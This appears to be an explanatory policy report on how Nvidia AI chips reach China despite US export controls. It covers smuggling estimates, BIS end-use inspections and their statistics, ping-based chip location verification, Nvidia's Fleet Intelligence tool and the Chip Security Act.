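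The testimony also makes the earlier denial harder to explain. Huang told the senators that he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. It stopped selling to the company in June 2025, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) recounts. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An investigation isn't proof of diversion, so Huang may have believed the May denial. But if the dates are right, he knew by then that officials suspected a large customer.

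Two senators had asked the Commerce Secretary in March 2026 to look into whether Huang's remarks misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Nvidia's denials carried some weight because it had invoices and a partial inventory that outsiders lacked, but they now look like poor evidence. The admission doesn't help much in counting the missing chips either, because Huang says that Nvidia can't control how its chips move through the supply chain and is learning from the press about companies that may have worked with Megaspeed.

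### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

Smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically enter China, so they leave out chips that a Chinese company's subsidiary buys for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. For about a year, sellers were unsure whether such sales still needed a licence, until BIS guidance confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did.

During that year, a seller who interpreted the rules loosely could ship to a Chinese subsidiary without applying to BIS. The sale would still leave an invoice and a customs entry, but BIS would have no application describing the buyer and its plans. Nvidia would report the revenue under China if the subsidiary bought directly from it, or under the server maker's country if the subsidiary bought from a server maker.

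The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, takes the guidance as a sign that American companies had made such sales. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) points out that BIS is letting companies keep using chips they bought without a licence, at least for now. That permission would make little sense if BIS thought there were no such chips, but it doesn't show how many there are. FDD also notes that orders to Southeast Asia rose sharply over the year, but American and local companies were also building data centres there. The chips from that year will stay in service, and the guidance does not add any requirement for chip producers to check where their orders end up.

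### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips do not appear in American sales records. According to the House Select Committee, US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee describes the leading model, the Ascend 910C, as comparable to the H100. On that basis, Huawei's output for the year would be at most about 200,000 H100 equivalents. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000. If China's lawful and smuggled chips together come to roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents, Huawei's maximum output would be about a tenth of that stock.

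The 200,000 figure could be too low. It comes from officials who run the export controls and have some reason to believe the controls are working, and it covers Huawei but not Chinese competitors such as Cambricon. Huawei has also obtained parts from abroad. The committee reports that TSMC made nearly three million of the main computing dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for an Ascend chip. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered the dies and passed them to Huawei. If each finished chip used two, Huawei would have had enough for nearly 1.5 million chips, several times the officials' estimate of a year's output.

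But an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as dies, and the committee says China's main memory maker has not reached mass production of it. A good estimate of Huawei's output therefore has to cover its stocks of dies and imported memory as well as its factories, and Huawei isn't obliged to tell a foreign government about any of them.

Chinese-made chips probably matter less for large training runs than their number suggests. Their software is unstable and badly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, and only two of them used Chinese chips. The count leaves out models whose developers kept the hardware secret, but the House Select Committee similarly reports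 that Chinese technology firms use domestic chips largely for less demanding inference. An uncounted Ascend chip can still help a training run indirectly by handling inference that would otherwise occupy an Nvidia chip.

### Trade statistics, satellites and public tenders

Some outside investigators have looked for the missing chips in commercial databases of individual shipments. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in all. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched more widely and found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half of one percent of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly,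 so its search would miss any that smugglers had misdescribed.

National trade statistics can reveal smuggling that is hard to see in single shipments, because two countries record the same trade. In a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Importers in China have no reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs, since only American law forbids the trade. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would have bought about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

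That is a large part of Epoch AI's estimated total, and it comes from a source that doesn't rely on prosecutors or dealers. But trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Two countries may classify the same machine differently, or one may record the port the goods passed through while the other records where they came from. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

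Satellite images and electricity use work best for finding chips at large sites. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Sastry and colleagues, so 660,000 H100s would draw about 840 megawatts before cooling, too much to hide in one place. But smuggled chips seldom go to one place. Dealers have described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one of 2,000. Even the largest order would need only about 2.6 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary data centre.

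Unrecorded chips are easier to look for at a known site. A building with 100 megawatts for its servers can run at most about 78,000 H100s. If its owner's purchase records account for only 20,000, an observer has good reason to ask what else is inside. The building would look the same from above whether it also held smuggled Nvidia chips, legal Huawei chips or ordinary computers. Detailed electricity readings would narrow the possibilities, but Chinese utilities hold them.

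Public tenders reveal very few chips but often name the buyer. Chinese universities and research institutes publish many of their purchases, and C4ADS found that they bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. FDD cites a New York Times report on procurement documents in which the military sought Nvidia chips for units working on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. The documents don't show whether the units received the chips, but they do show the intended use, which invoices and smuggling estimates don't. Tenders cover only public bodies, since private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance don't have to publish what they buy.

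## End-use checks

BIS sends officials to buyers' premises to get direct evidence of where chips end up, since court files, dealers and customs statistics give only indirect evidence. In a pre-licence check, officials visit a proposed buyer while the licence application is under review, to find out whether the company is real and the deal makes sense. In a post-shipment check, they visit after delivery to see whether the buyer has the goods and is using them as the licence requires.

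### One visit, step by step

To check the eight-chip server that went to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, BIS would normally send an export control officer, an enforcement official posted abroad to cover one country and the area around it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) counted 11 of these officers in nine places: Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore. The Singapore officer might cover Malaysia. BIS sends a two-agent "Sentinel team" to countries outside every officer's area, and the team usually completes 25 to 30 checks in a week.

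The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to make both kinds of check, but it can't give American officials a right to enter a building in Malaysia. The host government has to allow the visit, and the company has to let them in. Their leverage is that a company that refuses may lose access to American goods.

On site, the officials try to find out whether the company is what it claims to be and whether it received the item. If it did, they ask whether it still has the item, has used it up or has sent it on to another country. For a server, that would mean finding the machine and comparing its serial number with the seller's records.

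BIS then gives the check one of three results. "Favourable" means the officials found no violation. "Unfavourable" means they found one, or the company gave false information. "Unverified" means BIS couldn't tell, perhaps because it couldn't find the company or couldn't establish what had happened to the goods. About a quarter of checks end as unfavourable or unverified.

After an unfavourable check on a company, BIS uses an internal watch list so that its staff look harder at licence applications involving that company. It may refuse the licence. It may also add the company to the Unverified List, for parties whose good faith it couldn't confirm, or to the more restrictive Entity List, for those it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Agents in the United States also visit the exporter to find out what it knew. An exporter that knew about the violation faces higher penalties,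 and one that didn't gets a warning to be more careful.

### Checks in China

In China, BIS depends on the Ministry of Commerce to let its officials visit a company. Former BIS officials say the ministry has a history of obstructing these visits. In October 2022, the same month as the first countrywide chip controls, BIS tried to deter obstruction by putting a group of Chinese companies on the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. The ministry could still refuse a visit, but under a new policy, if BIS was unable to complete a check within 60 days, it could move the company from that list to the Entity List.

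Two months later Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the ministry had been "more forthcoming", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China*. Estevez wouldn't say whether BIS had managed to check any particular company. He added that he had seen such a change of attitude before, and that its value depended on how long it lasted.

There is little public evidence about how far the ministry cooperates in 2026. The H200 sales should have tested this, but few of the chips have shipped, so officials can't make many post-shipment checks. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the current head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

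The threat behind the 60-day policy may also have weakened. In autumn 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of companies it had sanctioned. Within days China announced limits on American access to rare earth magnets, partly in response, and the United States suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from the first half of 2026, describes the episode. After that, the ministry could reasonably doubt that BIS would put a large Chinese company on the Entity List over a missed inspection. Threatening to withhold chips is also less effective while the Chinese government is telling companies not to buy them.

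The Bureau of Industry and Security has since begun to pressure other governments. In its November 2026 rule, it warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. The warning doesn't specifically mention refused inspections, but a government that blocked them would have reason to fear these penalties.

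### How many checks BIS can make

BIS made 1,033 end-use checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in fiscal 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). In 2022, BIS made more than 1,100 checks in over 50 countries. The 2023 total appears to be the latest full count, because BIS had not published its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 when Bloomberg looked at the agency in 2026.

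AI chips account for an unknown share of those visits. BIS also controls firearms, fracking equipment and many other goods, and it made 1,304 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about half the total, because of concerns about Russia.

Four large American chip makers sold nearly twelve times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, and researchers had named Armenia as a route to Russia. BIS made only five checks there in two years and none in neighbouring Georgia, another suspected route. Countries outside an officer's area get a visiting team only every two or three years.

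Southeast Asia could present the same problem for AI chips. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in its November 2026 rule, only Singapore had a resident officer in 2024. BIS officials told Senate staff that they would make many more checks if they could hire more officers to post abroad.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put BIS's budget at $191 million and found that funding for its core export control work had stayed flat since 2010 after inflation. GAO found that BIS's total funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, a 52% increase after inflation. Both findings can be right because GAO counted the whole agency, including an office created in 2022 to protect American technology supply chains. That office received 104 of the 182 positions that BIS added. Enforcement, which carries out end-use checks, grew from 171 positions to 247.

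GAO mainly criticized BIS's planning. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and seems to have stopped using it after a year. BIS tracks the number of checks but not how long each takes or how many people it needs, so it can't easily show Congress what another million dollars would buy. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a new plan. The Senate staff also cited a House review in which a former official recalled only one BIS employee proficient in Mandarin.

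The head count at BIS fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024, Transport Topics reports. Congress nevertheless raised the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget by 23%, which would bring it from $191 million to about $235 million. Most of the increase is for hundreds of new enforcement jobs, and BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July 2026. It is unclear how many of the new staff will work abroad, where the checks happen.

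### An approved company with an empty office

A case that came to light in November 2026 suggests that pre-licence scrutiny can fail at a basic level. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation, describes a visit to the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Trump administration had allowed to build H200s into AI computers. The building, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, was a bare grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling where the lights should have been. The directory didn't list New Matrix, which was 17 months old and had left few traces online.

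The park's property managers had no record of New Matrix either, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a summary for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Company records linked its owners to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for businesses connected with the fund, but no government has confirmed this. The New York Times also found an empty office at a second approved company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

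A company with an empty registered office may still be legitimate, since a young firm may work at another address or may not have moved in yet. But a BIS officer who had gone to that office and couldn't find the company elsewhere would have had to record the check as unverified. So BIS may have approved the company without visiting, visited a different site, or accepted an explanation it hasn't published, though the reporting doesn't show which.

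Pressure to approve sales quickly would make the first of these more likely. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "rubberstamping" decisions had ended when Trump took office. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the due diligence needed to ensure buyers kept to their licence terms.

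The journalists simply went to the address and asked the receptionist, which is roughly what a pre-licence check involves. They did not need an inspection agreement with the Ministry of Commerce.

### What twenty visits can find

Outside China there are far more data centres than officers, so BIS has to choose. Assume that 5% of the sites in a region have passed chips on to someone else, that BIS picks 20 sites at random, and that its officials always recognise a site with missing chips. Each visit then has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. All 20 find nothing with probability 0.95<sup>20</sup>, about 36%, so:

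chance of finding at least one diverting site = 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

That is a respectable chance for perhaps a week's work by one team. It takes 59 visits to raise it to 95%.

The same 20 visits provide little information about how common diversion is. If chips are missing at one site, the natural estimate is that 5% of sites are diverting them, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If no chips are missing at any site, the true share could still be as high as 14%, or about 55 sites in a region with 400 data centres.

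Even if checks gave the exact share of sites that had diverted chips, they wouldn't show how many chips were diverted. The Super Micro servers, which went through one company, account for about half of the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases. If that company had been one of 400 sites, a random sample of 20 would have had a 5% chance of including it.

Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. It can borrow machines or set up dummies of the kind prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. If preparation fools officials half the time, each visit has a 2.5% chance of exposing a diverting site instead of 5%, and the chance that 20 visits find at least one drops to about 40%. The table extends the calculation, still assuming that 5% of sites are diverting.

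| Share of diverting sites that a visit exposes | Chance that 20 visits find one | Chance that 60 visits find one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 95% |
| Half | 40% | 78% |
| One in five | 18% | 45% |

If advance notice lets four out of five diverters escape detection, tripling the number of visits doesn't make up for it. A surprise visit can therefore catch as many diverters as several announced ones, but officials who need a foreign ministry's permission can seldom visit unannounced. A 60-day deadline puts pressure on the ministry but also gives the company up to 60 days to prepare.

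BIS chooses sites based on tips, odd shipping routes and doubtful applications, so the quarter of its checks that end badly or inconclusively can't be used to estimate how much trade is dishonest. Targeting does make BIS much more likely to find diversion. If officials can identify a group of sites where a quarter are diverting chips, 20 unannounced visits have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. One set of visits won't work well both for catching smugglers and for estimating how many there are.

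The ten or so approved H200 buyers in China would be easier to check. If each used three sites, BIS could visit every site in about 30 checks instead of sampling, but getting consent would be the main obstacle.

### What the inspectors can see

A visit shows that particular machines were in a building on a given day, but at a large site officials may not establish even that. A Sentinel team that makes 25 to 30 checks in a working week has about an hour and a half for each, including travel. A cluster of 20,000 H100s fills 2,500 eight-chip servers, and one official would need nearly seven hours to check their serial numbers at ten seconds each. Officials might instead count a sample of racks or accept the operator's list. Location checks made over the network could repeat the count far more often than visiting officials could.

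A count also needs something to compare it with. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites would have looked like a good result if import records hadn't shown that Megaspeed had brought in many more chips than Nvidia counted.

The result of an end-use check can go out of date, because a company can pass in March and sell the servers in April. Smugglers can move a large consignment within weeks, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did, so an officer who returned two years later might prove the crime but would be unlikely to recover the chips.

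An official can't tell by looking at the machines whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, and would have to ask for the operator's job records to find out. Like a shipment record, an end-use check supplies only the number and type of chips for the training formula.

Remote users are even harder to check. The data centre near Kuala Lumpur could have every server in place, with matching serial numbers, and rent all of them to a developer in Shanghai. A check of the hardware alone would come out favourable. Officials could compare the site's customer accounts with the list of expected remote users that an H200 licence requires, but the company may have supplied both. Officials also can't tell from a site visit whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

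Defenders of the checks can reply that BIS makes them to enforce the law rather than to study AI, and that a visit can help enforcement without being conclusive. Fear of a visit can make smuggling harder. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro defendants' dummy servers, staging them required more people and left more evidence. That didn't stop the defendants, though, and deterrence is hard to measure because nobody counts the sales that smugglers decided not to attempt. If officials visit a site every two and a half years and are fooled half the time, the chance of exposure is about 20% a year. That might worry a cloud company with a long-term business to protect, but probably not the owners of a shell company who expect it to exist for six months.

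The better-documented benefit of end-use checks is that they give investigators leads. The Los Angeles smuggling case of August 2025 involved ALX Solutions, a California company the defendants had formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists a failed end-use check in Singapore among the warning signs in the criminal complaint. The check gave investigators a reason to look at the company's shipping papers and bank transfers, though it didn't show what anyone had trained on the chips.

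Information about foreign buyers doesn't always reach the officials who need it. GAO found that BIS keeps its risk reports on these buyers on a classified site that few people at the Defense and Energy Departments can open, although both departments help decide licence applications. Energy officials sometimes don't know that a report exists. Within BIS, the licensing database that Senate staff examined in 2024 required exact matches in some search fields, so an officer who typed "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated".

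## Location checks made over the network

A data centre in a country without a resident export control officer may go two or three years between official visits. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Several researchers have proposed that chips instead respond to requests sent over the internet, which could happen every day. An official could then estimate a chip's location from how long its response takes.

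### Timing a reply

The official needs a landmark server, a computer whose location is known for certain. The server sends the chip a short message, which engineers call a ping, and times the reply. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the message and the reply together can't have covered more than 200 km, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. In general:

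greatest possible distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (milliseconds)

The true distance is nearly always smaller, because cables rarely run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip need time to handle the message. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is distant. The server can send many requests and keep the fastest reply.

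Radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious official would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. The table uses the fibre speed and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur.

| Reply arrives within | Chip is at most | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km away | It is in the region around Kuala Lumpur |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km away | It could be in Singapore or Thailand, but not in China |
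| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km away | It could be in southern China |

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China even at radio speed, so an imprecise check can show that a Malaysian buyer's chips are not in China. Ruling out China is harder in Vietnam because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, and a server there would need to reply in less than 1.5 milliseconds.

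A second landmark server narrows the area. Singapore and Penang are about 600 km apart. If a chip answers servers in both cities within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 km of each, which leaves an area about 200 km wide and 530 km long that includes Kuala Lumpur. The area will be larger in regions with few servers.

### Keys and silent chips

The timing is useful only if the official knows which chip answered, since any computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply quickly. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, a long number stored inside it. The server includes a new random number in each message, and the chip uses its key to turn that number into a signature. The server can check the signature without having the key. Because the random number changes each time, nobody can replay a chip's old answers.

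Someone in Kuala Lumpur could forward the message to a chip in Shenzhen and pass the answer back, but the round trip of about 5,000 km would add at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light. The key has to stay in the chip, because a computer in Malaysia with a copy of it could answer for a chip in China without that delay.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified up to 100% of chips.

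A smuggler's simpler option is to keep the chip off the internet. The official then gets no location, but the missing response is a lead. It is most useful if there is a list of chips and their buyers, so *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggests combining the timing method with a central registry. For example, Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. If all of Megaspeed's chips had been on a registry and able to respond to checks, officials would have had the serial numbers of the chips that didn't respond and the date each last did.

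However, many chips that don't respond would not have been smuggled. They may be in a warehouse, under repair, or kept offline for security. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that the method offers little visibility during shipping and storage, before the chips are installed. Suppose smugglers have 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips and none of these respond, while 5% of the other 99,000 fail to respond in a given week for ordinary reasons. About 5,950 chips would not respond, and only about one in six would be smuggled. An investigator would do better to look for a buyer whose whole order has stopped responding or never responded.

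### How CSET compared the methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ping-based checks with the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in October 2026.

The researchers reviewed five kinds of methods: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation has three main types: satellite positioning (GPS), which is the most familiar; inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to; and ping-based checks.

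CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. A video inspection, for example, can be staged, and Avellar points out that a buyer could fake the feed with AI. GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

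The CSET researchers compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspection did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. This result doesn't depend on a single estimate of how much smuggling occurs, but it could still be wrong if the model left out something important, such as a cheap way to copy keys.

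The gap is plausible given the costs. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, a tiny fraction of BIS's annual budget. Inspectors also have to travel to each site, whereas a landmark server could check the location of every chip there in minutes.

Inspection is still necessary, because a failed ping check only shows that the chip's location is unconfirmed. Someone has to go and look, or find the seller and ask. CSET regards inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Avellar similarly recommends timing checks first, then a video or site inspection if something looks wrong. CSET also expects the checks to deter some smugglers by making smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how many.

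CSET puts the accuracy of the ping-based method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back, and an unexplained delay of a tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km to the estimated distance. A smuggler who moved servers across Kuala Lumpur to an unapproved company would probably pass the check, although an inspector at the original site would notice that the servers had gone. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an adversary with ample resources could fake an approved location for a chip.

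### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software that can do part of this job. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their own chips across several data centres. The software is free and uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

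On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips, far fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025. Until now the tool has been optional, and a company reselling its chips illegally had little reason to install it. The new requirement could reach customers who would not have volunteered.

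How much the tool matters depends on details that Nvidia hasn't announced. Its release gave no start date or list of covered chips, and didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support attestation, the signed self-reporting the tool relies on. If that is right, the check would not cover older chips, including the H200s that BIS has approved for China and the H100s that smugglers have already taken there.

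Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get chips. He was more worried about the November licensing rule, which he said risked "vilifying an entire region" and added compliance requirements for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

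### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change its policy at any time, and other chip companies don't have to follow it. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check. The bill would apply to advanced AI chips sold abroad and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. By February 2026 it had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location verification, so it has a commercial interest in the bill.

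The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, came out against the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its engineers may not have agreed. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the story from MIT Technology Review, reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

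Foster is not a neutral source, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the account easier to believe. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia can probably make a chip answer a ping and sign its reply, and IAPS judged the software both feasible and cheap. But nobody has yet shown that the system works across millions of chips when some owners are trying hard to defeat it, so it is fair to call it "untested" in that respect.

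Other critics worry that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips if they think Washington can monitor or disable them. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In reply, *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". This answers the objection to the bill itself, but a foreign buyer could still reasonably wonder whether location checks are a first step towards remote controls. IAPS, which favours location checks, has also discussed how regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, checked before it could connect.

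Some people who want tighter controls think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that the version a House committee approved in March 2026 calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so dishonest buyers could prepare. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable".

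The choice of method may matter more. Under the committee's text, on-site audits are one of several acceptable mechanisms. Rehman reads it as leaving the choice to Commerce, while Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would choose and counts that in the bill's favour. Newsroom America lists companies' own attestations among the options, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found that inventory software wasn't secure enough. If Commerce accepted it anyway, a company could comply with the law using a method that a smuggler could fool.

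In December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House had approved its version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this Scott's first signal of support for them. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

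### What a located chip is doing

Even a perfect location check would miss most of what an observer wants to know about foreign AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. The chip would reply to a ping the same way whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. CSET likewise says the method can't show who is using a chip.

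CAIS Action Fund presents the check's privacy as an advantage, since it doesn't reveal what models a customer is training or what the chips are computing. Even law-abiding customers, such as banks and hospitals, might refuse a check that did. But this privacy also means that the check can't distinguish a training run from inference, or either of them from an idle machine that is still switched on. For the training-compute formula, it can help confirm the number of chips, but not the share of peak speed or the length of the run.

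Fleet Intelligence collects more data than a ping does, because customers also use it to monitor their chips' performance and health. This data might show how heavily a cluster was used, but not what it was used for. Nvidia has said that customers can use the tool to verify their chips' location and identity for BIS audits. It hasn't said whether the agency will see the other data, or any data between audits.

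## Who rents chips abroad

A location check can confirm that a server is in Malaysia, but not which company is using it. An investigator can learn a good deal from the customer's name alone. A bank that rents a thousand chips probably uses them for banking, but Alibaba, whose models are among the best in China, may be using them to train its next AI model.

### A data centre in Johor

The New York Times found Alibaba at the end of one such chain in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there on Alibaba's behalf, in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Chips used this way never have to enter China, because a developer's engineers can send data and software to the machines over the internet and download the finished weights.

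As with chip sales, each company in such a chain normally knows only its neighbours.

| Party | Whom it deals with | What its files normally contain |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker or distributor | The operator | The buyer's name, the number of chips, the delivery address |
| Landlord (YTL in Johor) | The operator | The tenant's name, floor space, power supply |
| Operator (Speedmatrix) | The customer or a reseller | The name on the account, chips rented, payments |
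| Reseller, if there is one | The operator and the customer | The customer's name |

If the customer comes through a reseller, even the operator may not know who the customer is. The landlord could probably work out from the power supply that its tenant runs AI servers, but before November 2026 American rules gave it little reason to ask whom the tenant ran them for. In its questions and answers on the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognised that the roles can be divided further, with different parties owning the building, guarding it, owning the chips, controlling who can log in, and using the machines.

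Alibaba could not have bought the chips so easily, since sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy the same chips without one and rent them all to Alibaba. Renting can be almost the same as buying in practice, since an operator may buy a cluster only after one customer has agreed to rent all of it for years. But if Alibaba buys the chips, BIS should receive an application naming it, whereas if it rents them, the seller's invoice names the Malaysian company and Alibaba appears only in the operator's rental contract.

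### How much Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, no American rule required operators outside China to report their Chinese customers, so most of what outsiders know about the scale of these rentals comes from individual cases.

Megaspeed is the largest. According to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, it bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. In October 2026 it was building another large one at Kota Tinggi in Johor. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes a headline for another of the outlet's stories that links Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former top executive, to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

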